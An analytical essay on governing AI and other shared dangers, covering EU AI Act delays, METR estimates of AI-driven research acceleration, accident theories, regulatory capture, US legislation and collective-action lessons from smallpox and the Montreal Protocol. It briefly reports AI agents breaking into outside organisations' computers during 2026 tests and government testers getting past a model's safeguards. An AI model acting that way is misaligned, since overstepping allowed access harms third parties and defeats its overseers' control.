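The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law so far. The European Commission's 2021 draft classified systems mainly by their intended use. It proposed banning a few uses and imposing strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. It contained no specific duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and negotiators spent much of the following year working out how to cover the models behind such products.

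| Date | Step | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 2022 | Member states agree their position | 19 |
| June 2023 | European Parliament agrees its position | 25 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political deal | 31 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans begin to apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | 51 |
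| July 2026 | Amending law postpones the high-risk duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | New date for most high-risk duties | 79 |
| August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 87 |

The EU postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems less than a week before they were due on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A shortage of capacity was one reason for the delay. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and some member states had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce the rules. Commercial and national interests also mattered. Companies lobbied for lighter rules, and in late 2023 France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding duties for general-purpose models, partly to protect their own developers.

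The postponement is weak evidence about the governance of catastrophic risks, because it mainly affects uses such as hiring and credit. The duties for general-purpose models, which include risk assessments for the most capable ones, began to apply in August 2025 as planned.

AI advanced a long way during those months. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. That is about a 60-fold increase between the negotiations over general-purpose models and the month the duties began to apply. A correction METR made in March 2026 could reduce the increase to about 50-fold. The tasks mostly involve software,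 and a longer time horizon does not make a model more dangerous by the same factor.

The pace may have risen since then. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, which Anthropic's researchers use mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

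Estimates of how much faster AI benchmark scores are rising depend heavily on method. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's index of benchmark scores has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors, so a legislator reading the public version has to trust METR's judgement.

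If Anthropic really has doubled its pace and keeps it up, it would make as much progress during the 16-month postponement of most high-risk duties as it would previously have made in 32 months. With METR's wider range, the equivalent is between 21 and 48 months. A legislature can therefore fall further behind without working any more slowly.

### How organisations come to accept danger

Even after a rule is in force, the agency that enforces it learns about a technology largely from the organisations that operate it, and those organisations may stop recognising a danger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA. Engineers first found damage to a booster seal in 1981, on the second shuttle flight. The design did not allow for any damage, but the engineers concluded from their analysis that the seal still had a margin of safety,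 and they accepted the risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

Before the Challenger disaster, NASA staff found damage a third of the way through a booster seal and described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, objected that the designers had not expected any damage, so its presence showed that something was wrong. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather. They could not prove from their data that cold caused the damage, and their managers overruled them.

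In Vaughan's account, managers followed the safety rules, and each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it. She rejected the simpler explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. An inspector who checked only whether staff had followed procedure would have found little wrong.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and where failures spread too fast for people to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, closed valves blocked the backup supply, and a relief valve stuck open while a control-room light suggested that it had shut. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. Extra safety devices may not prevent such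 accidents, because each adds new interactions. Perrow concluded that societies should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, though he thought people could make other risky systems, such as chemical plants and air travel, safer.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that ran dangerous systems, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, with very few serious accidents. They found that leaders put safety first, staff trained constantly, several people checked the same thing, and junior staff had the authority to stop an operation. For example, a low-ranking sailor could halt a landing on an aircraft carrier. This work became known as high-reliability theory, and it suggests that regulators should look at how an organisation trains its staff and treats those who report mistakes.

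Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the American record with nuclear weapons. He expected this to be a hard test for Perrow's theory, since the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, but he found many near-disasters. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a bear he had mistaken for an intruder and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong signal, and pilots prepared to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

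Sagan also found a case in which a backup created a new danger. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its radar station at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report if an attack destroyed the station. In 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one had gone off, commanders could have lost contact with both the station and the bomber, as they would have expected in a Soviet attack.

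Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow, and that officers' wish to avoid blame had stopped the services learning from their mistakes. But supporters of high-reliability theory can point out that no accidental nuclear explosion or war occurred. Perrow's theory doesn't say how often accidents should happen, so the record can't refute it. The near-disasters matter to a regulator whichever theory is right, because they show how much can go wrong inside an organisation without outsiders hearing of it.

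### Too many rules, or rules for the wrong people

Governments can misjudge a technology as well as respond to it slowly. *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), argues that regulators tend to replace hard questions about an unfamiliar technology with easier ones about a familiar technology. In 1865 the British Parliament required a person with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of every self-powered road vehicle, which kept it to walking pace. Parliament did not repeal the law until 1896. In AEI's view, lawmakers were applying their experience of runaway horses to machines that were easier to control.

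The 1865 law seems to have had a more sensible aim, since it also required the person with the flag to warn riders and help horses past the engine. AEI gives no figures to support its claim that many more people came to harm because the law had discouraged them from learning about fast vehicles. Its broader advice to regulate from experience makes sense when early mistakes are small, but is of little help with a technology whose first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

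Some rules that follow a scare have large benefits as well as large harms. In July 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused severe birth defects, and that an official at the Food and Drug Administration had kept it off the US market. By October Congress had passed a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. Thalidomide was a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that moves an issue up the political agenda. Congress could act that quickly partly because Senator Estes Kefauver had spent more than two years on hearings and a drug bill. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) later estimated that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16, and that patients lost more than they gained from the law. Critics replied that the decline had started before the law and had also occurred in other countries.

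Companies can also turn rules to their own advantage, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler (1971) explained it with much the same reasoning as Olson's. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $1 each and earns one company $60 million. The company has good reason to spend millions lobbying for it, but a customer has no reason to give up an afternoon to oppose it. An agency can also depend on the knowledge of a company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and the agency's staff did not fully understand a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

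A company's support for regulation needs careful interpretation. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of commercial AI models by government agencies or licensed outsiders, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI. Large companies can afford such tests more easily than small ones. But the proposal would also block any model that reached certain capabilities without matching safety measures, which could include Anthropic's own. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warned in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that scholars often allege capture on thin evidence. Whether a rule serves the public worse than the available alternatives is a better test of capture than whether a company supports it.

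Regulators have the same mental limits as the people they regulate. *A behavioral approach to the rational choice analysis* argues for comparing imperfect people in markets with imperfect people in government, and for asking which institutions help them cope with ignorance. Markets have an advantage because, as Baumgartner and colleagues point out, competitors replace companies that fail to adapt, while government institutions rarely disappear. But replacement works only if the failure harms mainly the company and leaves others to learn from it. A laboratory that starts a pandemic mostly harms people who had no part in its decisions.

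### Building capacity in advance

Governments can keep technical staff in permanent posts so they don't have to start looking for experts after a disaster. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff test leading models, often before release. In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the American team got past its safeguards in most cases using publicly known methods. This is good evidence that such bodies help governments notice problems, but there is less evidence that they speed up legislation. The institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, and in its first two years Parliament passed no law on frontier AI, although the government had promised one in July 2024.

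The US Congress had its own advisory office on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 until Congress cut off its funding in 1995. In 1983 the office reported that there was little scientific evidence for using lie detectors to screen employees. Congress took until 1988 to ban most private employers from doing so, though the report may have improved the law. Critics also complained that the office's studies often took too long to be useful.

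Lawmakers can also write review dates into a law. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the Act's bans and list of high-risk uses every year, and the Commission can change some technical thresholds without a new law. Review dates help with Collingridge's dilemma because lawmakers can start with a modest rule and correct it as they learn.

An expiry date is riskier because a law can lapse when almost nobody has voted to end it. US rules on protecting dangerous chemicals from terrorists expired in July 2023, and inspectors lost their authority. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend the rules, but one senator's objection blocked a quick vote in the Senate. A law that stays in force until lawmakers change it avoids this problem, though an outdated rule may then last for decades.

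### US law after the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the computers of outside organisations during tests at leading American developers. Some members of Congress already had proposals when this focusing event occurred. In June, Representative Jay Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

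At first the Senate seemed likely to move quickly. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

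The momentum lasted less than three weeks. On 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before November's elections as "essentially shut". *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the elections. The White House and six companies signed a voluntary accord that day, but Congress had passed no new AI safety law by the end of November.

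The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, and many of them want tighter rules. House members of both parties also formed an AI safety caucus to help Congress respond to incidents. Yet Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own committees' powers. Such a panel could have eased the shortage of attention, so this conflict of interest may prolong it. President Trump can also veto bills, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain.

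The incidents have had more effect on the content of bills. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her version would leave stricter state laws in place, whereas the Senate draft would have overridden state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, so the bill may lose some Republican support as it becomes stronger.

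California passed a law on frontier AI in September 2025 and New York followed in December, both before the summer's incidents. In November 2026 Democrats took full control of six more state governments, which may lead to new laws in 2027. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two subjects. The clearest change voters made directly was to pass more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, as Crowell & Moring report. Those measures may protect local electricity and water supplies, but they do little to control what an AI agent does once it is running.

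## Free riding on protection against shared dangers

Actors that pay the full cost of a safety measure but receive only part of the benefit invest too little in it, as the example of the five laboratories showed. The shortfall can be large. Suppose ten countries can buy protection against pandemics in units that cost $1 million each. Each unit protects all ten equally, whoever pays for it. The first unit is worth $20 million to each country, the second $10 million, the tenth $2 million and the twentieth $1 million.

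A country that weighs the full $1 million cost of a unit against only its own benefit will not buy the twenty-first unit, which is worth about $950,000 to it but about $9.5 million to the ten countries together. Together, they would do best to buy 200 units, because the 200th is worth $100,000 to each country and so just covers its cost. Acting separately, they buy 20, a tenth as many.

If a unit of protection costs *c* and brings a benefit *b* to each of *N* countries, one country gains from buying it alone when *b* is greater than *c*, and the group gains when *N* × *b* is greater than *c*. Free riding is a danger when the cost lies between *b* and *N* × *b*. Barrett (2016) starts from this condition in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*. He argues that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily when it holds, but coordinate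 fairly easily when each wants to do what the others do.

Larger groups fall further short of the best total. With 20 countries instead of ten, the voluntary total is still 20 units, but the best total rises to 400. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian derives the same result for computer systems whose reliability depends on many people's work. He also shows that whoever cares most about reliability can end up doing all the work. Similarly, if one country values every unit twice as highly as the rest do, it buys 40 units and the others buy none. It might do better by committing in advance to pay nothing. The others would then buy 20 units, and the first country would save $40 million while losing protection that it values at about $27 million.

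### How efforts add up

In these examples, protection depends on the total of all contributions. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that it can also depend on only the smallest or largest contribution. If three countries contribute 5, 3 and 1, the level of protection is 9 when it depends on the total, 1 when it depends on the smallest contribution, and 5 when it depends on the largest.

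| What decides protection | Level of protection | Whose extra unit would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of all efforts | 9 | Any country's |
| The weakest link | 1 | Only that of the country contributing 1 |
| The best shot | 5 | Only that of the country contributing 5 |

Hirshleifer found that under-provision tends to be milder in the weakest-link case, and worse in the best-shot case, than when protection depends on the sum of contributions. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this ordering in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. A country that is the weakest link cannot free ride, because any cut it makes reduces its own protection too. In the best-shot case, the countries contributing 3 and 1 could stop contributing without losing any protection. But the ordering depends partly on the model. In Varian's model, the best-shot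 case is no worse than the sum, because only one actor contributes in either case.

In weakest-link problems, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful member, so a group can get stuck at a low level of protection even though all its members would prefer a higher one, much as in a stag hunt. Varian also shows that when members' costs differ, protection tends to fall as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom safety is very expensive.

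### Weakest links: smallpox and laboratory leaks

A disease is eradicated only when every country has eliminated it. In the 1960s rich countries had already rid themselves of smallpox, but they had to keep vaccinating because travellers could bring it back. In *Eradication versus control* (2004), Barrett shows that eradication can resemble a stag hunt, if the last country would gain from eliminating the disease once all the others had done so, or a prisoner's dilemma, if it would not. The prisoner's dilemma would be much harder to solve, because the World Health Organization has no power to punish states.

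Smallpox eradication did not look like a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett reports that eradication was worth about as much to India as to the United States, which saved about $150 million a year in vaccination costs. The extra cost to India was only about $17 million. India needed help more than a new incentive, because it had tried to eliminate the disease on its own and failed for lack of technical and managerial skill.

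*Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a comparison of smallpox with malaria, recounts that a WHO conference in 1960 urged countries to run their smallpox campaigns at the same time, so that they would not keep reinfecting one another. But Brazil and many African countries declined to start vaccination programmes. The WHO could encourage them to do more only after it received dedicated money for smallpox in 1967.

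Eradicating smallpox cost little compared with its benefits. The Center for Global Development estimates that from 1967 to 1979, international donors spent $98 million and the countries where smallpox was still common spent $200 million. Barrett estimates that eradication saves the world about $1.35 billion a year, and that the United States would have earned 50 times its outlay even if it had paid the donors' entire share.

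The smallpox eradication campaign was chronically short of funds, and countries other than the United States, especially Sweden, had to fill the gap. Barrett suggests that the United States held back partly because it hoped others would pay and thought they should. The savings from eradication were also spread so thinly within each country that nobody lobbied hard for them. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007), Barrett concludes that the effort "very nearly failed". Free riding was therefore a problem even in a case where the simple theory predicts that a rich country would pay.

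A gap in vaccination in one place can delay the worldwide eradication of polio for years. In 2003 the Nigerian state of Kano suspended polio vaccination because of rumours about the vaccine, and the virus spread from Nigeria to countries that had been free of it. The target date for eradication was about 2005, but wild poliovirus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan twenty years later.

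Laboratory safety is close to a weakest-link problem. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, the virus killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham. Suppose nine laboratories each have a 0.1 per cent chance of a leak in a given year and one other has a 5 per cent chance. The chance of at least one leak is about 5.9 per cent. Making the nine careful laboratories perfectly safe would reduce that only to 5 per cent, while bringing the other one up to their standard would reduce it to 1 per cent.

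When safety depends on the least careful laboratory, minimum standards, inspections and help for the worst performers are suitable remedies. Reducing the number of laboratories that hold a dangerous agent also helps, and governments eventually confined the known smallpox stocks to two. Making one laboratory pay for all the damage works less well because, as Varian notes, a partner who expects full compensation has no reason to be careful, even when safety requires care from both. He recommends setting a standard of due care instead and holding liable only those who fall below it.

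Some AI risks have the same structure. If criminals could steal a dangerous model from any of several companies, they would choose the one with the poorest security. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the Future of Life Institute's grades for companies' preparations for extreme risks in the summer of 2025, which were uneven and mostly poor. Anthropic received the highest grade, a D, while Zhipu AI and DeepSeek scored zero. The grades reflect the judgement of the institute, a campaigning non-profit, about each company's plans and research, so they do not measure the chance of an accident.

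### Best shots and sums

The first effective vaccine against a new disease is a best-shot good if its makers share it, because the world needs only one. The same is true of an openly published method for detecting when an AI system is hiding its aims. If such a method cost $100 million to develop and were worth $60 million to each of five companies, no company would develop it alone, though together they would gain $200 million. If it were worth $120 million to each, any of them would gain by paying the full cost, but each might wait for another to do so.

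Public grants, prizes and promises to buy a successful product suit this case, and they should go to the teams most likely to succeed. Requiring every company to spend the same amount would mostly pay for duplicate or second-rate work. Some competition still makes sense when nobody knows which approach will succeed.

Inventing a safeguard and using it can be different kinds of problem. One laboratory can invent a vaccine, but eradicating the disease requires vaccination everywhere. Similarly, one company can publish a safety method for AI, but if using it makes models slower or more expensive, each company has a reason to leave it out. A prize for inventing the method doesn't remove that reason. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of De Neufville and Baum's primer separates AI problems that depend on one actor from those that depend on a combination of actors.

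General risk reduction is usually closer to the sum of everyone's contributions. Each tonne of pollution avoided, or each security flaw repaired in widely used software, reduces the danger a little. The remedy is to change the price of contributing. In the pandemic example, if a common fund paid 90 per cent of each unit's cost, the buyer would pay $100,000, and countries would keep buying up to the 200th unit. Fines for causing harm can have the same effect. But somebody has to pay into the fund or impose the fines, and states can free ride on that too.

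### The Montreal Protocol

Damage to the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, follows the sum rule. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, do the same harm wherever people release them. Scientists first described the danger in 1974. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

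The United States had a strong reason to phase out CFCs even if no other country did. It accounted for nearly half of world CFC use in the mid-1970s, and its government expected the phase-out to prevent many cases of skin cancer among Americans. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the country did not face a prisoner's dilemma, because it would have gained from carrying out the Montreal Protocol's terms whether or not others joined. American companies also led the search for substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The company earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from CFCs.

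Countries with less to gain might still have stayed out, and factories could have moved to them, so the treaty banned members from trading CFCs with non-members. Suppose a country saves $60 million a year by staying outside and using cheap CFCs, but loses $2 million a year in trade for each country that joins. Once more than 30 countries have joined, it loses more by staying out than it saves. Inside Climate News explains in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* that the shrinking market outside the treaty eventually made joining the better choice.

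Threats to restrict trade often fail because sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat was believable mainly because members feared production would shift to non-members, which gave them their own reason to block the trade. When Russia seemed likely to break its commitments, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that this worked.

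Poorer countries had contributed little to the damage to the ozone layer and wanted cheap refrigeration. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, examines why China and India ratified the treaty, and credits its success to negotiations that produced a fund for developing countries and rules for sharing substitute technologies. Barrett adds that payments from the fund shifted the collective-action problem to rich countries, which now had to be induced to pay. The payments also made the threat of trade sanctions fairer, because a poor country no longer had to choose between losing trade and bearing the whole cost of switching to substitutes.

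Every UN member state has now ratified the treaty, and its results are unusually clear. Sunstein reports that emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 per cent and that their atmospheric concentration had been declining since 1994. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

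Some cheating occurred. Air samples showed that emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell sharply after the findings became public and the Chinese authorities acted.

### Large profits and no substitute

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gases, was far less successful. According to Sunstein, influential American studies suggested that the United States would lose from the agreement even if everyone complied. He argues that the two treaties fared so differently mainly because of their perceived costs and benefits. The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw, responding to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objected that the comparison understated important differences between ozone loss and climate change, and that cost-benefit analysis is not a reliable method for such questions. Sunstein's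 explanation could be right even if the second criticism is correct, because governments may act on bad estimates.

Trade sanctions were also harder to design for climate change, because making almost any product releases greenhouse gases. Barrett thought it virtually impossible to calculate the emissions from making every traded good. The calculation has proved feasible for a few goods, and since January 2026 the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports such as steel and cement.

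*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists several features that made the ozone problem easier to solve than it first appears, including a tangible harm, scientific agreement and reasonable substitutes. Frontier AI lacks most of them. Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and dangerous AI development, unlike CFCs, cannot be measured by sampling the air. DuPont could give up CFCs and sell their replacements, whereas a company whose main business is advanced AI has nothing comparable to sell. A government that restrained its developers would avoid the accidents they might have caused, but would give up income and military advantages that a rival might gain.

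The trade measures carry over better. Very few factories make the most advanced AI chips, so a group of states could refuse to supply countries that stayed outside a safety agreement. Members would have a reason to cut off supply if they feared that risky development would otherwise move abroad. But chip companies would lose large sales, and an excluded country would have a strong incentive to build its own factories.

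Advanced AI as a whole may have no substitute, but particular practices do. A company can release a model through its own servers instead of letting anyone download it, or train it without detailed material on making pathogens. An agreement restricting only practices that have substitutes would sacrifice less profit than a general halt and would be closer to the ozone case.

*Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying the protocol's principles of equity, flexibility and accountability to antibiotic resistance. Antibiotics are another hard case, because they bring large private benefits and doctors often have no replacement. The OECD counted the procedure for gradually tightening limits among the treaty's main innovations, but that procedure suits damage that builds up over decades better than it suits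 sudden disasters.

### Few actors and dominant actors

Free riding may be less of a problem at the AI frontier because few actors are involved. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a public good to pay for all of it. The United States was such a member for both smallpox eradication and protection of the ozone layer. The AI frontier has only a handful of companies and two leading states, the United States and China, and some of them may also gain enough to provide safety on their own.

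Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, formally proves Olson's idea that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation without outside enforcement. In his model, even three countries can be too many for some problems, while 200 are few enough for others. Barrett's later work adds that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains, because deterring free riders then takes penalties so severe that no country believes the others will impose them.

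Whether an AI company gains from taking a safety measure on its own depends largely on the measure's cost. Suppose that a company would bear a tenth of the losses from a serious accident in its industry, through lost customers and stricter regulation. Spending $1 billion on research that prevented $20 billion of expected damage would benefit the company, because its own share of that damage would be $2 billion. If a delay cost it $10 billion in sales and prevented $50 billion of damage, the company would lose money, because it would avoid only $5 billion of its own losses. A few large companies can therefore be expected to supply a fair amount of safety research without agreeing to slow down.

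A company's share of the loss also shrinks as the possible disaster grows. A company worth $500 billion can lose at most that amount, so it would bear no more than 5 per cent of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Mandatory insurance could make it bear more of the loss, but no insurer could cover the largest cases. States are better candidates for Olson's role of the member with enough at stake to pay for a shared good alone. A catastrophe that killed 1 per cent of people in every country would kill more than three million Americans and about 14 million Chinese, so either government would have reason to spend heavily on prevention whatever the other did.

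Even a dominant state can supply only some kinds of protection by itself. It can pay for a best-shot good, such as a safety method, and contribute heavily to protection that depends on total effort. When protection depends on the weakest link, it has to help raise standards in laboratories it doesn't control, much as donors helped poorer countries eliminate smallpox. Those countries wanted to be rid of the disease, but a rival AI developer may want the help and still refuse the inspections that come with it.

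## Experiments and field studies of groups facing a shared loss

According to the simple theory, people free ride whenever they would have to give up more to protect the group than they would personally gain. Researchers have tested this with games in which volunteers play for real money and the group can lose its savings, and by studying villages whose members could ruin a shared pasture or fishery.

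### Saving for a common target

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, gave students in groups of six €40 each. In each of ten rounds, players paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and then saw what the others had paid. If the group collected at least €120, the players kept whatever they had left, and the money in the account paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it collected less, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the group. Players knew their group's probability from the start.

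| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Each player's average earnings if all pay €20 | Each player's average earnings if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Missing the target was reasonable for the groups in the bottom row, since reaching it would have cost them more than the loss they could expect otherwise. The top row is the real test of cooperation, because reaching the target there was worth five times as much as paying nothing, and half the groups still missed it.

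Selfishness alone can't explain those failures. A selfish player does best by paying the missing €20 if the other five pay €100 in total, but by paying nothing if they pay nothing, because one player cannot reach the target alone. The game therefore resembles a stag hunt. Players can also divide the cost in many ways, so even if they all want to reach the target, each may hold back in the hope that somebody else will pay the rest.

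The economist Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the study, told IPS that groups that failed could learn to do better if they played again. A group that failed to prevent an irreversible catastrophe could not try again.

Real countries and companies also differ in wealth. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90 per cent version and compared it with groups whose members started with between €20 and €60. Poorer players contributed a larger share of their money than richer ones. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also found that poorer players contributed disproportionately.

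### A threshold that nobody can locate

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to collect. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't. They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each of the ten members €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

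| What the players knew | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150 chips, loss of €15 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150 chips, loss between €10 and €20 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200 chips, loss of €15 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200 chips, loss between €10 and €20 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

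Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce it. When players knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and two groups failed, each because one player bought far fewer. When players didn't know the threshold, at least three-quarters bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

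The payoffs explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips, the last 15 chips cost the tenth player €6 and save that player €15, so buying them is worthwhile. If the threshold could instead be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip after the first 100 reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Every chip also pays each player €0.05, so the buyer gets back €0.20 for a chip that costs €1, while the group as a whole gains €2, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

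In theory, buying a chip can be worthwhile even if players don't know the exact threshold, as long as the possible range is narrow enough that each chip removes enough risk to justify its price. With these payoffs, the range would have to be narrower than about 16 chips, for example from 143 to 157. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted such a dividing line and found that players' behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around it.

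*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that other researchers have also found that cooperation collapses when the threshold is uncertain. But people still contribute more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

This is a problem for the governance of AI and pathogen research, because nobody knows how capable a model must be, or how many laboratories must handle a virus, before a catastrophe becomes likely. Better science would help, but perhaps only if it greatly narrowed the range of possible thresholds. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead, for example with trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol. They also point to the MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships, which set technical standards for oil tankers. Such a standard becomes more attractive as more countries adopt it,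 because tankers that meet it can use more ports.

### Punishment and talk

In 2000 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published an experiment in which players in groups of four each received 20 tokens per round. Every token a player contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the contributor lost 0.6. Players contributed an average of 38 per cent of their tokens over ten rounds, and 16 per cent in the last round. When they could pay to reduce one another's earnings, they contributed 85 per cent on average and 91 per cent in the last round.

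Purely selfish people would not pay to punish anyone in the last round, because they would have no later rounds in which to benefit. Some players punished even when Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups after every round. Contributions in those games averaged 58 per cent with punishment and 19 per cent without.

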